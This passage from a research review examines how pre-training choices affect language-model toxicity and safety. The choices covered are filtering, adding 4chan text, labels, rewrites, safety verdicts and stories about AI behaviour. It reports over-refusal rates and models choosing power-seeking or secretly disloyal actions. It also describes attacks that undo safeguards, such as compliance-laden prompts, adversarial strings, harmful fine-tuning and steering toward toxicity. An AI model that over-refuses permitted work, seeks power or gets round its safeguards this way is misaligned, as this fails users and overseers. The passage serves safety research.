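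Removing all mention of harmful outcomes, including the warnings, brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Li and colleagues use this trade-off to argue for labelling text during pre-training instead of removing it.

Their result is less of a problem for *Deep Ignorance* than it may seem. The first filter removed one phrasing of a fact but left the fact in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents by subject, which is closer to the filter that worked. Their filtered models lost little general ability, perhaps because specialised biology overlaps less with the rest of a web corpus than drug warnings do with other facts in a small invented world.

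### Knowledge and tone

Together, these experiments give good evidence that filtering can remove much of a model's knowledge when that knowledge is specific and confined to relatively few documents. Filtering may be less effective at removing a tone. Hostile language is spread across the corpus, in novels, reviews, quoted insults and arguments, so a model might still learn it from whatever text remains. The point about tone is an inference, because none of these teams removed a tone as thoroughly as they removed a subject.

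O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, which need only a certain style of response. To test this, they attacked two of the SafeLM team's chatbots, one trained on an ordinary corpus and the other on a filtered one. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more harmful compliance.

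| Attack | Ordinary corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model was safer with plain requests but more harmful after a prompt full of compliant answers. The mixture account predicts a smaller advantage under such a prompt, but not a reversal. Filtering may not be the cause, because the models' file names suggest that they also differed in post-training and that the filtered model's corpus contained rewritten text and warning tags.

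Longpre and colleagues' results offer some further support, since removing a whole data source barely changed how their models continued toxic openings. Rathi and Radford's account of refusal is also consistent with this, since the words that make up an insult remain in the data after filtering.

Differences between the filters could also explain the contrast. The blocklist caught 98 percent of the target biology papers and web pages in its test, while GPT-4o caught 79 percent of toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test. Technical terms make a subject easy to find, and a toxicity filter that missed as little as the blocklist might work much better than existing ones. Filtering did make Longpre and colleagues' models write less toxic text, so it has some effect on tone. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to character traits.

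A direct test would apply token filtering to hostile language and then give the model a hostile persona. If filtering affects tone as it affects medical knowledge, the abuse should be clumsy and unconvincing, like the chatbot's answer about bone cysts. It should be fluent if the model can rebuild the tone from other text.

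## Pre-training experiments that add toxic text

Adding text from a hostile forum to a small model's pre-training data made the model write more toxic text by default, but also made that toxicity easier to suppress. When its toxicity was suppressed, the model was less toxic than one trained without the forum text. Later experiments partly support this result, as they also found that exposure to toxic text helps a model recognise it. The evidence that such exposure makes a finished chatbot safer is much weaker and does not cover hostile personas.

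### Why a rare feature overlaps with others

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that developers should judge a corpus by how the model behaves after post-training. They start from superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than its activations have dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Steering along one direction then disturbs every feature that overlaps with it. If toxic text is rare in the corpus, toxicity might share its direction with unrelated concepts, and subtracting that direction could damage the rest of the model's output.

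To measure overlap, they define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. For example, three features in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees each have an entanglement of 0.5. If they lie at 0, 80 and 100 degrees instead, the first feature's entanglement falls to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94. A network can therefore reduce one feature's entanglement by increasing that of others.

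Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues built a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this lower bound is √(8/44), or 0.43. Three generators produced the training data. Each produced four distinct sequences of symbols, and each sequence counted as one feature. The team varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the network ten times on each mixture.

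Features from the other two generators had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare generator were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that level as the generator's share of the data grew. This is probably because training reduces the average error, and confusing a rare sequence with a common one adds little to that average, so training does little to separate them.

The toy network is far more crowded than a language model. As the number of features grows, the lower bound on their overlap approaches 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. The limit is 0.5 for 4 dimensions but only 0.03 for 1,024, the size Li and colleagues give for their language model. Features in trained networks can overlap more than the bound requires, as they did in the toy networks, but a large model has much more room to keep a rare feature separate.

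### Adding 4chan text to a language model

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data for every model included about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, so the total reached up to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

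Li and colleagues' experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot of it, because C4, which they treat as completely clean, contains some toxic pages. In Mendu and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o judged 2.1 percent of C4 pages toxic, which would come to about 400 million tokens in Li and colleagues' C4 data if those pages were of average length.

The added posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing would score 25 percent, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2 percent without 4chan text, 32.8 percent with a 20 percent share and 31.4 percent with a 25 percent share. The models also became steadily better at identifying toxic statements, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that filtering made models worse at this.

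To test whether this improvement was visible inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise toxic ToxiGen statements. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with a 25 percent share of 4chan text than in the one without any (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, a more useful difference because steering works best on such heads.

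They also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the other, including "stupid" and "worst". Both lists also contain names of groups, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second. Steering away from such a direction might therefore suppress mentions of a group as well as abuse of it, as some toxicity filters do.

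### Suppressing the toxicity

Li and colleagues then steered the models with inference-time intervention, which changes selected attention heads instead of a whole layer. They picked the 30 heads out of 384 with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity while the models generated text. They tried weak, medium and strong shifts. In a separate test, they prompted the models to produce respectful, unbiased output.

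The table compares the clean model with one whose pre-training data was 10 percent 4chan text. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, run from 0 to 100, and are based on 3,000 prompts from each test set. Loss is the average of −log p on ordinary web text, so a higher value means worse prediction.

| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
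| Clean, polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, polite prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

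Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both test sets. With weak steering, it became the less toxic of the two. Its ToxiGen score fell from 49.5 to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only from 41.4 to 36.3, and the two models' losses remained nearly equal. The polite prompt also worked better on the model with 4chan text, lowering its RealToxicityPrompts score by 21 points with almost no effect on the clean model's.

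Methods that change the model's parameters gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| 4chan share | ToxiGen after fine-tuning | ToxiGen after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
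| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused, but left those models only slightly less toxic than the clean model. Preference training barely changed the clean model's toxicity, but lowered toxicity by another 10 points in the model trained on 10 percent 4chan text. The preference training result is the most relevant to chatbot developers, who routinely use that method and rarely steer activations.

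### How well the results support the claim

Li and colleagues trained two small models per mixture, which is not enough to support their description of the work as a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. All the toxic text came from one board, with its own slang and targets. Adding angry product reviews or novels with villains might have a different effect.

They chose the 10 percent share because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering on ToxiGen, then used ToxiGen again to compare it with other methods. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate its advantage. However, every share they tried gave lower toxicity under steering than the clean model did, and preference training showed a similar pattern, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

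The advantage also depends on the test set. Medium steering of the model trained with 4chan text and strong steering of the clean model led to similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. With these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but on RealToxicityPrompts it scored 14.3 against 13.3. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If the steering directions came from those probes, the steering was fitted to ToxiGen but not to RealToxicityPrompts, which would help explain the difference.

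Perspective was also the only tool used to score the output. It often misses implied hatred, so a steered model that continued a hateful statement in polite language could receive a low toxicity score.

The side effects of steering don't fit the entanglement explanation well either. Steering along a less entangled direction should disturb less of the model's other output, but medium steering raised loss by 0.23 in the model trained with 4chan text and by only 0.12 in the clean model. The 4chan model still lost less language ability per point of ToxiGen toxicity removed, perhaps because steering acted on toxicity more strongly rather than because it left other features alone. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement directly in their language models, where the number of features is unknown.

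Strong steering made the model trained with 4chan text much worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell from about 7 to 4 percent. This also makes it harder to interpret a test with adversarial strings found by computer search, because a model that writes less coherently may give fewer usable answers. Without steering, the strings made both this model and the clean model comply with at least 80 percent of 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, the rate was 38.5 percent for the model trained with 4chan text and 46 percent for the clean model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

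Larger corpora may already contain enough toxic text for a model to form a clear concept of it. The 10 percent share was about 2 billion tokens, while a 500-billion-token corpus with C4's toxic share of 2.1 percent would contain more than 10 billion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer OLMo-3-7B towards malice after 12 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training. If large corpora do contain enough, adding more toxic text would help only if its share of the corpus matters more than its amount. The toy network results don't show which matters more, because the share and amount of its rare features increased together.

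Li and colleagues did not try a hostile persona or ask for a hostile register, and they mention role-play only as a subject for future work. Their closest test was prompting the model with ToxiGen statements, many of which are hateful. Scores under steering were low, so these short hostile openings did not usually cancel the effect of steering. The experiments did not test whether steering would still work if a system message told the model to be a hateful person throughout a conversation.

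### Tests by other teams

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested the claim that training on toxic text helps a model recognize it. They took OLMo 1B near the end of its pre-training and repeated the training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5 percent of them with Reddit documents that had failed the original corpus's toxicity filter. Only 34 million of the new tokens came from sentences that their classifier marked as definitely toxic.

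The model became better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, but it also wrote more toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve recognition, which suggests that the toxic sentences themselves matter, at least for recognizing toxicity. Li and colleagues' experiment lacked this control, and its models with 4chan text had also seen more text overall and more forum talk.

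Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the toxic sentences kept in the documents but excluded from the loss. The model still used these sentences as context when it learned to predict the harmless text that followed, such as a calm reply to an insult. It recognised toxicity better than the model trained to predict everything, without the marked rise in toxic output. The advantage persisted after the team trained all the models to follow instructions.

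This may help explain why Minder and colleagues saw little benefit from filtering. Their filtered model never used harmful text as context for anything else. Wang and colleagues did not test steering, persona prompts or jailbreaks. Their probes show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

Some evidence favours removing toxic text, though mostly for base models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.4 percent of the corpus, significantly reduced measured bias in very small models and slightly lowered their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose untreated models also became more toxic as the share of 4chan text grew. The disagreement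 is about the effects after post-training.

Besides adding or deleting toxic text, developers may be able to suppress its effect during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies the tokens to suppress using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a given behaviour, in this case toxicity. It reports up to 10 times less toxicity than in a model trained without this method, and up to 3 times less than with alternatives such as preference training. Developers can compute the estimates with a model a fraction of the size of the one being trained.

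*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest related test, which trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The paper comes from the group behind SafeLM and reuses SafeLM's data. Three models started training on material derived from harmful documents after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pre-training, and trained only on safe text before that point. A fourth model trained only on safe text.

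Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four base models. Introducing the other material after 20 or 60 percent of training gave the safest results, and the pattern was similar after post-training. This supports the view that a model needs some contact with harmful subjects. But the experiment does not replicate the 4chan result, because the harmful documents had been rewritten with explanations, turned into refusals or marked with warning tags. Raw abuse from a forum may not have the same effect. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a pattern closer to Li and colleagues' after adding stories of misaligned AI.

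Larger models may tolerate unfiltered text better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough benefit from text that developers would normally discard as poor, while models trained with little compute perform worse with it. This finding is about performance, so it doesn't show how keeping hostile text in the corpus affects toxicity.

### The last stretch of pre-training

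The effect of added text may also depend on when in training it is added. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers, based partly on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. All six then went through the same post-training.

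After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy with web text and by 24.0 points in the copy with safety text. The preference data rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. It came from UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues also used to make their models less toxic. The same kind of training can therefore lower toxicity scores while weakening refusals.

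The safety text worked better when it came last. Refusals on one test fell by 44.2 points when Lu and colleagues followed it with 500 million tokens of filtered web text, and by 25.2 points when they reversed the order. Explicit refusal language was not the main cause of the protection. A copy of the model trained on essays and rules about good AI behaviour had more of this language in its training text but gained no consistent protection.

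The team also repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead of preference training. Both copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text. A different model, Pythia-1B, showed the same pattern after preference training.

The protection shrank as the final stretch became a smaller part of pre-training. It was 9.1 points when the model had already trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. A developer of a large model would therefore probably need much more than 500 million tokens to get a similar effect. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests. A harm classifier found at most a weak difference between its answers and those of the copy with web text.

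These results make it harder to predict what toxic text would do in a full training run. Li and colleagues did not vary when their models saw the 4chan posts. Wang and colleagues added their toxic text at the very end of training, where even a small amount improved recognition. They did not measure whether that affected refusals.

### The same direction can add toxicity

Someone who can steer a model away from toxicity by subtracting a direction from its activations can also steer it toward toxicity by adding that direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked more strongly when the activations for a concept translated more directly into the model's output, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models and 24 sets of concepts. If toxic text in pre-training makes the activations for toxicity translate more directly into output, it should strengthen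 steering both toward toxicity and away from it.

There is some evidence that steering can make a model's output harmful. The OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o malicious by adding it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that steering towards concepts such as anger occasionally produced offensive output. Li and colleagues steered only away from toxicity, so they did not measure whether 4chan text in pre-training makes a model easier to turn hostile.

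A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer, and users cannot switch the steering off. If the company releases the weights, anyone can run the model without steering. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unsteered model trained with added toxic text was more toxic than the model trained without it, scoring 46.1 against 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Preference training is harder to switch off because it changes the weights, but it may not remove the underlying ability. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found that direct preference optimisation bypasses toxic directions without removing them. The paper also reports that a model can still clearly distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally while harmless fine-tuning weakens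 its refusals, so this distinction alone is not enough to make a model refuse.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives more hopeful evidence that safety training does more than teach models to refuse. With refusal disabled, models with full safety training still produced far fewer harmful responses than they would have if they had learned only to refuse. In OLMo, this additional change was more developed after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, which may be related to the much larger gain from preference training in Li and colleagues' models. The experiment did not test whether more toxic text in the pre-training corpus makes this change easier.

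Users who can only write prompts might also benefit if the model has a clearer concept of toxicity. In the mixture account, adding hostile text raises the starting weight of hostile speakers and may also make the model better at telling them from others. In an invented example, hostile speakers have a weight of 4 percent in the original corpus, and one sentence in the prompt changes the odds of a hostile speaker by a factor of 3. After hostile text is added, the weight is 10 percent and the factor is 10.

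| Corpus | No prompt | One polite sentence | One hostile sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hostile text | 4% | 1.4% | 11% |
| More hostile text | 10% | 1.1% | 53% |

Each figure is the probability of a hostile speaker. With more hostile text, this probability is higher by default, slightly lower after a polite sentence and much higher after a hostile one. The differences in the first two columns are in the same direction as Li and colleagues' results on ToxiGen, where the model with 4chan text scored higher without a prompt and lower after a request for respectful output. Their experiment did not include a request to be hostile, which would correspond to the last column.

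## Pre-training experiments that label harmful text or add a wanted persona

A developer can keep harmful text in the training data and teach the model what kind of text it is, or add passages that show how the assistant regards it. In most experiments so far, these methods reduced harmful output more than filtering did. The protection often depends on someone supplying a label or speaker marker when the model is in use. None of the teams tested these methods with a persona like those that made ChatGPT abusive in 2023.

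### Labels for good and bad sentences

In conditional training, the developer puts a label before each passage, and the model learns to predict text given its label. CTRL, the model Gehman and colleagues prompted with a Wikipedia label, was trained this way. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to toxicity, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with the Detoxify classifier, then put a "good" token before sentences under a toxicity threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they gave the model the good token first.

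With no other prompt, the labelled model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Detoxify both assigned the labels and graded the output, so this result is circular in the same way as those of many filtering experiments. The labelled model did about as well as the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage and, after fine-tuning, at classifying text.

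The team also trained a model on filtered data, dropping the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. It wrote much less toxic text than the ordinary model, but more than the labelled one. Filtering applied to whole documents, while the labels applied to single sentences, so a long, mild novel with a few abusive lines would stay in the filtered corpus with those lines unmarked. Part of the labelled model's advantage may therefore come from the finer scale of the labels.

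Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts meant to draw out offensive replies. In each of ten rounds, it received some of the most successful earlier prompts and wrote 20 new ones. After the last round, the labelled model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model. But its toxicity score rose with every round and showed no sign of levelling off, as the mixture account predicts when an attacker keeps improving the prompt.

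Another method, which trains the model to give toxic sentences a low probability, resisted these prompts best. It also made the model much worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

Labels worked better the earlier they started. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal information, the leakage score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Post-training is normally much less than a tenth of training.

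### What a label does in the mixture account

In the mixture account, a label is further evidence about the speaker. Suppose hostile speakers have a weight of 5 percent, and the classifier gives the good label to 10 percent of hostile text and 97 percent of other text. The good label multiplies the odds of a hostile speaker by 0.10/0.97, or about 0.1, which lowers the probability of a hostile speaker from 5 to 0.5 percent. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the hostile text would have the same effect, because it would keep the same text that gets the good label.

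Because the labelled model was trained on the hostile text, it should still be better than a filtered model at recognising such text and imitating hostile speakers. In the same example, the bad label multiplies the odds of a hostile speaker by 0.90/0.03, or 30, and raises the probability of one to 61 percent. One hostile sentence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it only to 34 percent.

A good label doesn't protect against a persistent attacker either. If the label and the prompt count as independent evidence, two hostile sentences raise the hostile probability to 35 percent after a good label, compared with 84 percent without one.

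### Labels in plain words

A label can also be an ordinary sentence. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA scored 2,000-token passages for toxicity with Perspective. They compared numeric labels, such as "toxicity: 0.1", with sentences, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most passages that scored 0.5 or more as toxic, and many that scored under 0.1 as non-toxic. Passages in between had no label, so the model also learned from unlabelled text.

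The team tested models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. With the non-toxic phrase in front of each prompt, this rate was 61 percent lower than in an ordinary model. Replacing the toxic passages with milder ones, the team's version of filtering, lowered it by 17 percent. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70 and 20 percent.

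The comparison favours the labels because the two methods used different cutoffs. The filter removed only the 4 percent of passages that scored 0.5 or more. The non-toxic phrase preceded passages that scored under 0.1, about a third of the corpus. Prompting with that phrase therefore steered the model towards the mildest third, whereas the filtered model had learned from almost everything. Stricter filters did better, but the team stopped at a threshold of 0.35 because it would have been hard to find enough mild text to replace what a stricter filter removed.

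Most of the benefit disappeared when the team left the phrase out of the prompt. The model had apparently learned a distinction from the labelled text, but its default writing had changed little. Prabhumoye and colleagues also point out that the toxic label would make the model write toxic text. Any user could type one of these labels, since they are ordinary words.

The study qualifies the finding that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. When the team replaced toxic passages with milder ones, the model's detection of offensive text improved by 2.5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the model with labels in plain words. When they deleted the most toxic 2.5 percent of documents without replacing them, detection got 8 percent worse. That comparison rests on one pair of small models, but it suggests that some of the decline attributed to missing toxic text may depend on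 what, if anything, replaces it.

### SafeLM's rewriting, refusals and warning tags

SafeLM combined labels with several kinds of new text. Its developers, whose filtering result appeared earlier, describe four additions in *Safety Pretraining*.

They began by having Llama 3.1 rewrite moderately harmful pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. One page was about a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The subject stays in the corpus, but a careful speaker now discusses it. Longpre and colleagues' Wikipedia result hinted that calm text dilutes hostile voices only on the subjects it covers. If so, it makes sense to add calm text about the same subjects as the harmful pages.

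The developers rewrote the worst pages as conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They replaced "User" and "Assistant" with names and roles, such as a student and a teacher, so that the training text would show many kinds of people refusing. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

Finally, they inserted a warning tag into harmful text, at random positions that made up 5 percent of its length. When SafeLM generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and chooses among the rest as usual.

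The developers added these parts one after another and measured compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Adding the refusals to the rewritten text lowered compliance from 33.6 to 25.1 percent. Then adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent, and adding the tags lowered it to about 8 percent. When the tags appeared only in post-training, compliance was about 30 percent.

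These figures don't show what each part would achieve alone, and the amount of safety text grew along with the number of methods. They also measure how well refusals last through the mathematics training. Before that training, all the chatbots complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their corpus.

Minder and colleagues later measured SafeLM's over-refusal rate at 33.2 percent, about twice that of their own models. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, the rate fell to 17.3 percent, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the finished chatbot's safety therefore seems to have come from refusing too much, although SafeLM's developers found no over-refusal problem on a different test.

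Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, after the same post-training. On four tests of general ability, SafeLM averaged 27.4 percent and SmolLM2 48.0 percent. SafeLM scored 26.6 percent on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The safety text may not be the main reason for the gap, because the two models may differ in how much ordinary text they learned from. SafeLM's developers found no loss of general ability compared with models trained on raw web text.

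### Safety verdicts after each passage

A randomly placed tag can come before the harmful sentence it is supposed to mark. Li and colleagues, who introduced the invented medical world in *Beyond Safe Data*, therefore inserted a safety label after each passage. They split every document into passages of up to about 100 words, ending each at the end of a sentence where possible. A small safety classifier labelled each passage "safe" or "unsafe", with a category for unsafe text. After each "unsafe" label, the team added the end-of-document token.

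The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the text. When it writes, it predicts a verdict after each passage and stops if the verdict is unsafe. Post-training used the same format, except that the model also labels the user's request before it answers.

In the medical world, adding verdicts to the filtered text lowered the success rate of one attack from 30.6 to 7.6 percent and of the other from 43.2 to 2.2 percent, without reducing accuracy on safe questions. The model could presumably still work out the forbidden answers but had learned not to give them.

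Li and colleagues then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text that its publishers had already filtered for quality and safety. The model resisted attacks better than an ordinary model and SafeLM did, both when the attacker wrote the start of its answer and when an automated search looked for strings that made it comply. It caught 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for a model that had seen verdicts only in post-training. The wider range of text in pre-training seems to have taught it to recognise more kinds of harm.

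This method could help against a persona shift in a way that labels before the text can't. A persona prompt might still make the model start in a hostile voice, but the next verdict would stop it. The team did not test personas, though. The verdicts can also only be as good as the classifier behind them, so a character who is merely contemptuous might never receive an unsafe verdict.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model with verdicts complied with 7 percent of harmful requests, while the ordinary model and SafeLM complied with more than 75 percent. But Li and colleagues had mixed 30 of each model's original post-training examples into the harmful data, and had made the model with verdicts begin each answer with the token that opens a verdict. Without these two measures, which someone who downloads the model would have no reason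 to take, it complied with 79.5 percent of harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning also raised its compliance rate, from 0 to 20.8 percent.

### Marking dangerous knowledge

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a label to make refusal more precise. Their method, token inoculation, is a version of the inoculation prompting that Tan and colleagues used in fine-tuning. They gave finished chatbots more pre-training, so their results don't show what the label would do in a model trained from scratch.

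The team put a special token before the hazardous sentences, about 40 percent of the total, in a collection of biology texts. They then fine-tuned each chatbot on 2,000 hazardous questions in two forms, teaching it to give the hazardous answer when the token came before the answer and to refuse when there was no token. When the model is in use, the company running it never supplies the token.

They compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same questions. The figures are for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

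| Training | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Refusals and marked answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |

The chatbot trained only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the one trained with marked answers turned down 33. The difference was smaller when the chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing one. The first then refused 48 percent of virology questions and the second refused 30 percent.

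Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowing the hazardous answers makes a chatbot refuse more selectively. They varied the share of correct answers in the marked training data from 30 to 100 percent and kept everything else the same. Across 24 runs, chatbots that knew more hazardous answers tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54. This is more direct evidence than the 4chan experiment gave that knowing harmful material can help a model refuse it better.

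Typing the token into a question did not make the model give the answers, and refusals rose slightly. But the knowledge stays in the model. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights from their analysis, and those attackers could put the token where training put it. Filtering is therefore safer for a model that anyone can download. The team studied only knowledge, so their result doesn't show whether a token could confine a hostile tone in the same way.

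### Text about how AI systems behave

If post-training selects the assistant from characters the model has already learned, stories about AI systems may matter more than their share of the corpus suggests. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used unfiltered text. For another, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, which made up about 9 percent of the pre-training text. The other two used the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

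The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it chose and why it rejected the alternative. To test the models, the researchers used 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers wrote matching synthetic documents for only about two-thirds of the questions.

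| Base model's training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for good behaviour, and the model trained with stories of bad AI had none. Neither model had learned a consistent preference for seizing power. Stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions the researchers had not written documents for.

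The mixture account can explain why 1 percent of the text was enough. In the prompt, the speaker was an AI assistant facing a serious choice. Few ordinary documents fit that description, so the new stories probably made up a large share of those that did. Adding well-behaved AI characters mainly reduces the weight of other AI characters and hardly affects the weight of a rude forum user. The stories may therefore do little to prevent harmful output when a prompt replaces the assistant with a human villain, though the researchers did not test such a prompt.

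All four models then went through the same post-training, including 150,000 safety conversations followed by preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with stories of good behavior.

The model trained on stories about badly behaved AI started out slightly worse than the unfiltered one but ended up better after post-training. The researchers suggest that more exposure to the unwanted behaviour made it easier to find and suppress in post-training. The 4chan team gave the same explanation for its own result, and it is tentative in both cases. The safety conversations dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, and hardly at all with AI systems seeking power, so it isn't obvious how they would have targeted the behaviour in the stories.

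The stories may also have helped simply because each one explained why the AI had rejected the good option, so the model was trained on both sides of the choice thousands of times. Post-training could then have made a model already familiar with the choice more likely to pick the better option. The result could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per corpus.

When the researchers added the stories of bad AI only near the end of pre-training, some of the resulting models were still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. Any benefit from bad examples therefore seems to depend on training with a lot of other text afterwards, or perhaps on using more examples, since the late versions used about a tenth as many.

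Adding stories of good behavior only at the end of pre-training worked almost as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on the stories throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end. The stories lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

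### A persona that comments on the corpus

In synthetic persona pre-training, a method from Minder and colleagues, short first-person reflections by a character appear throughout the corpus, and post-training then makes this character the assistant. Stories about well-behaved AI systems, by contrast, describe them from the outside.

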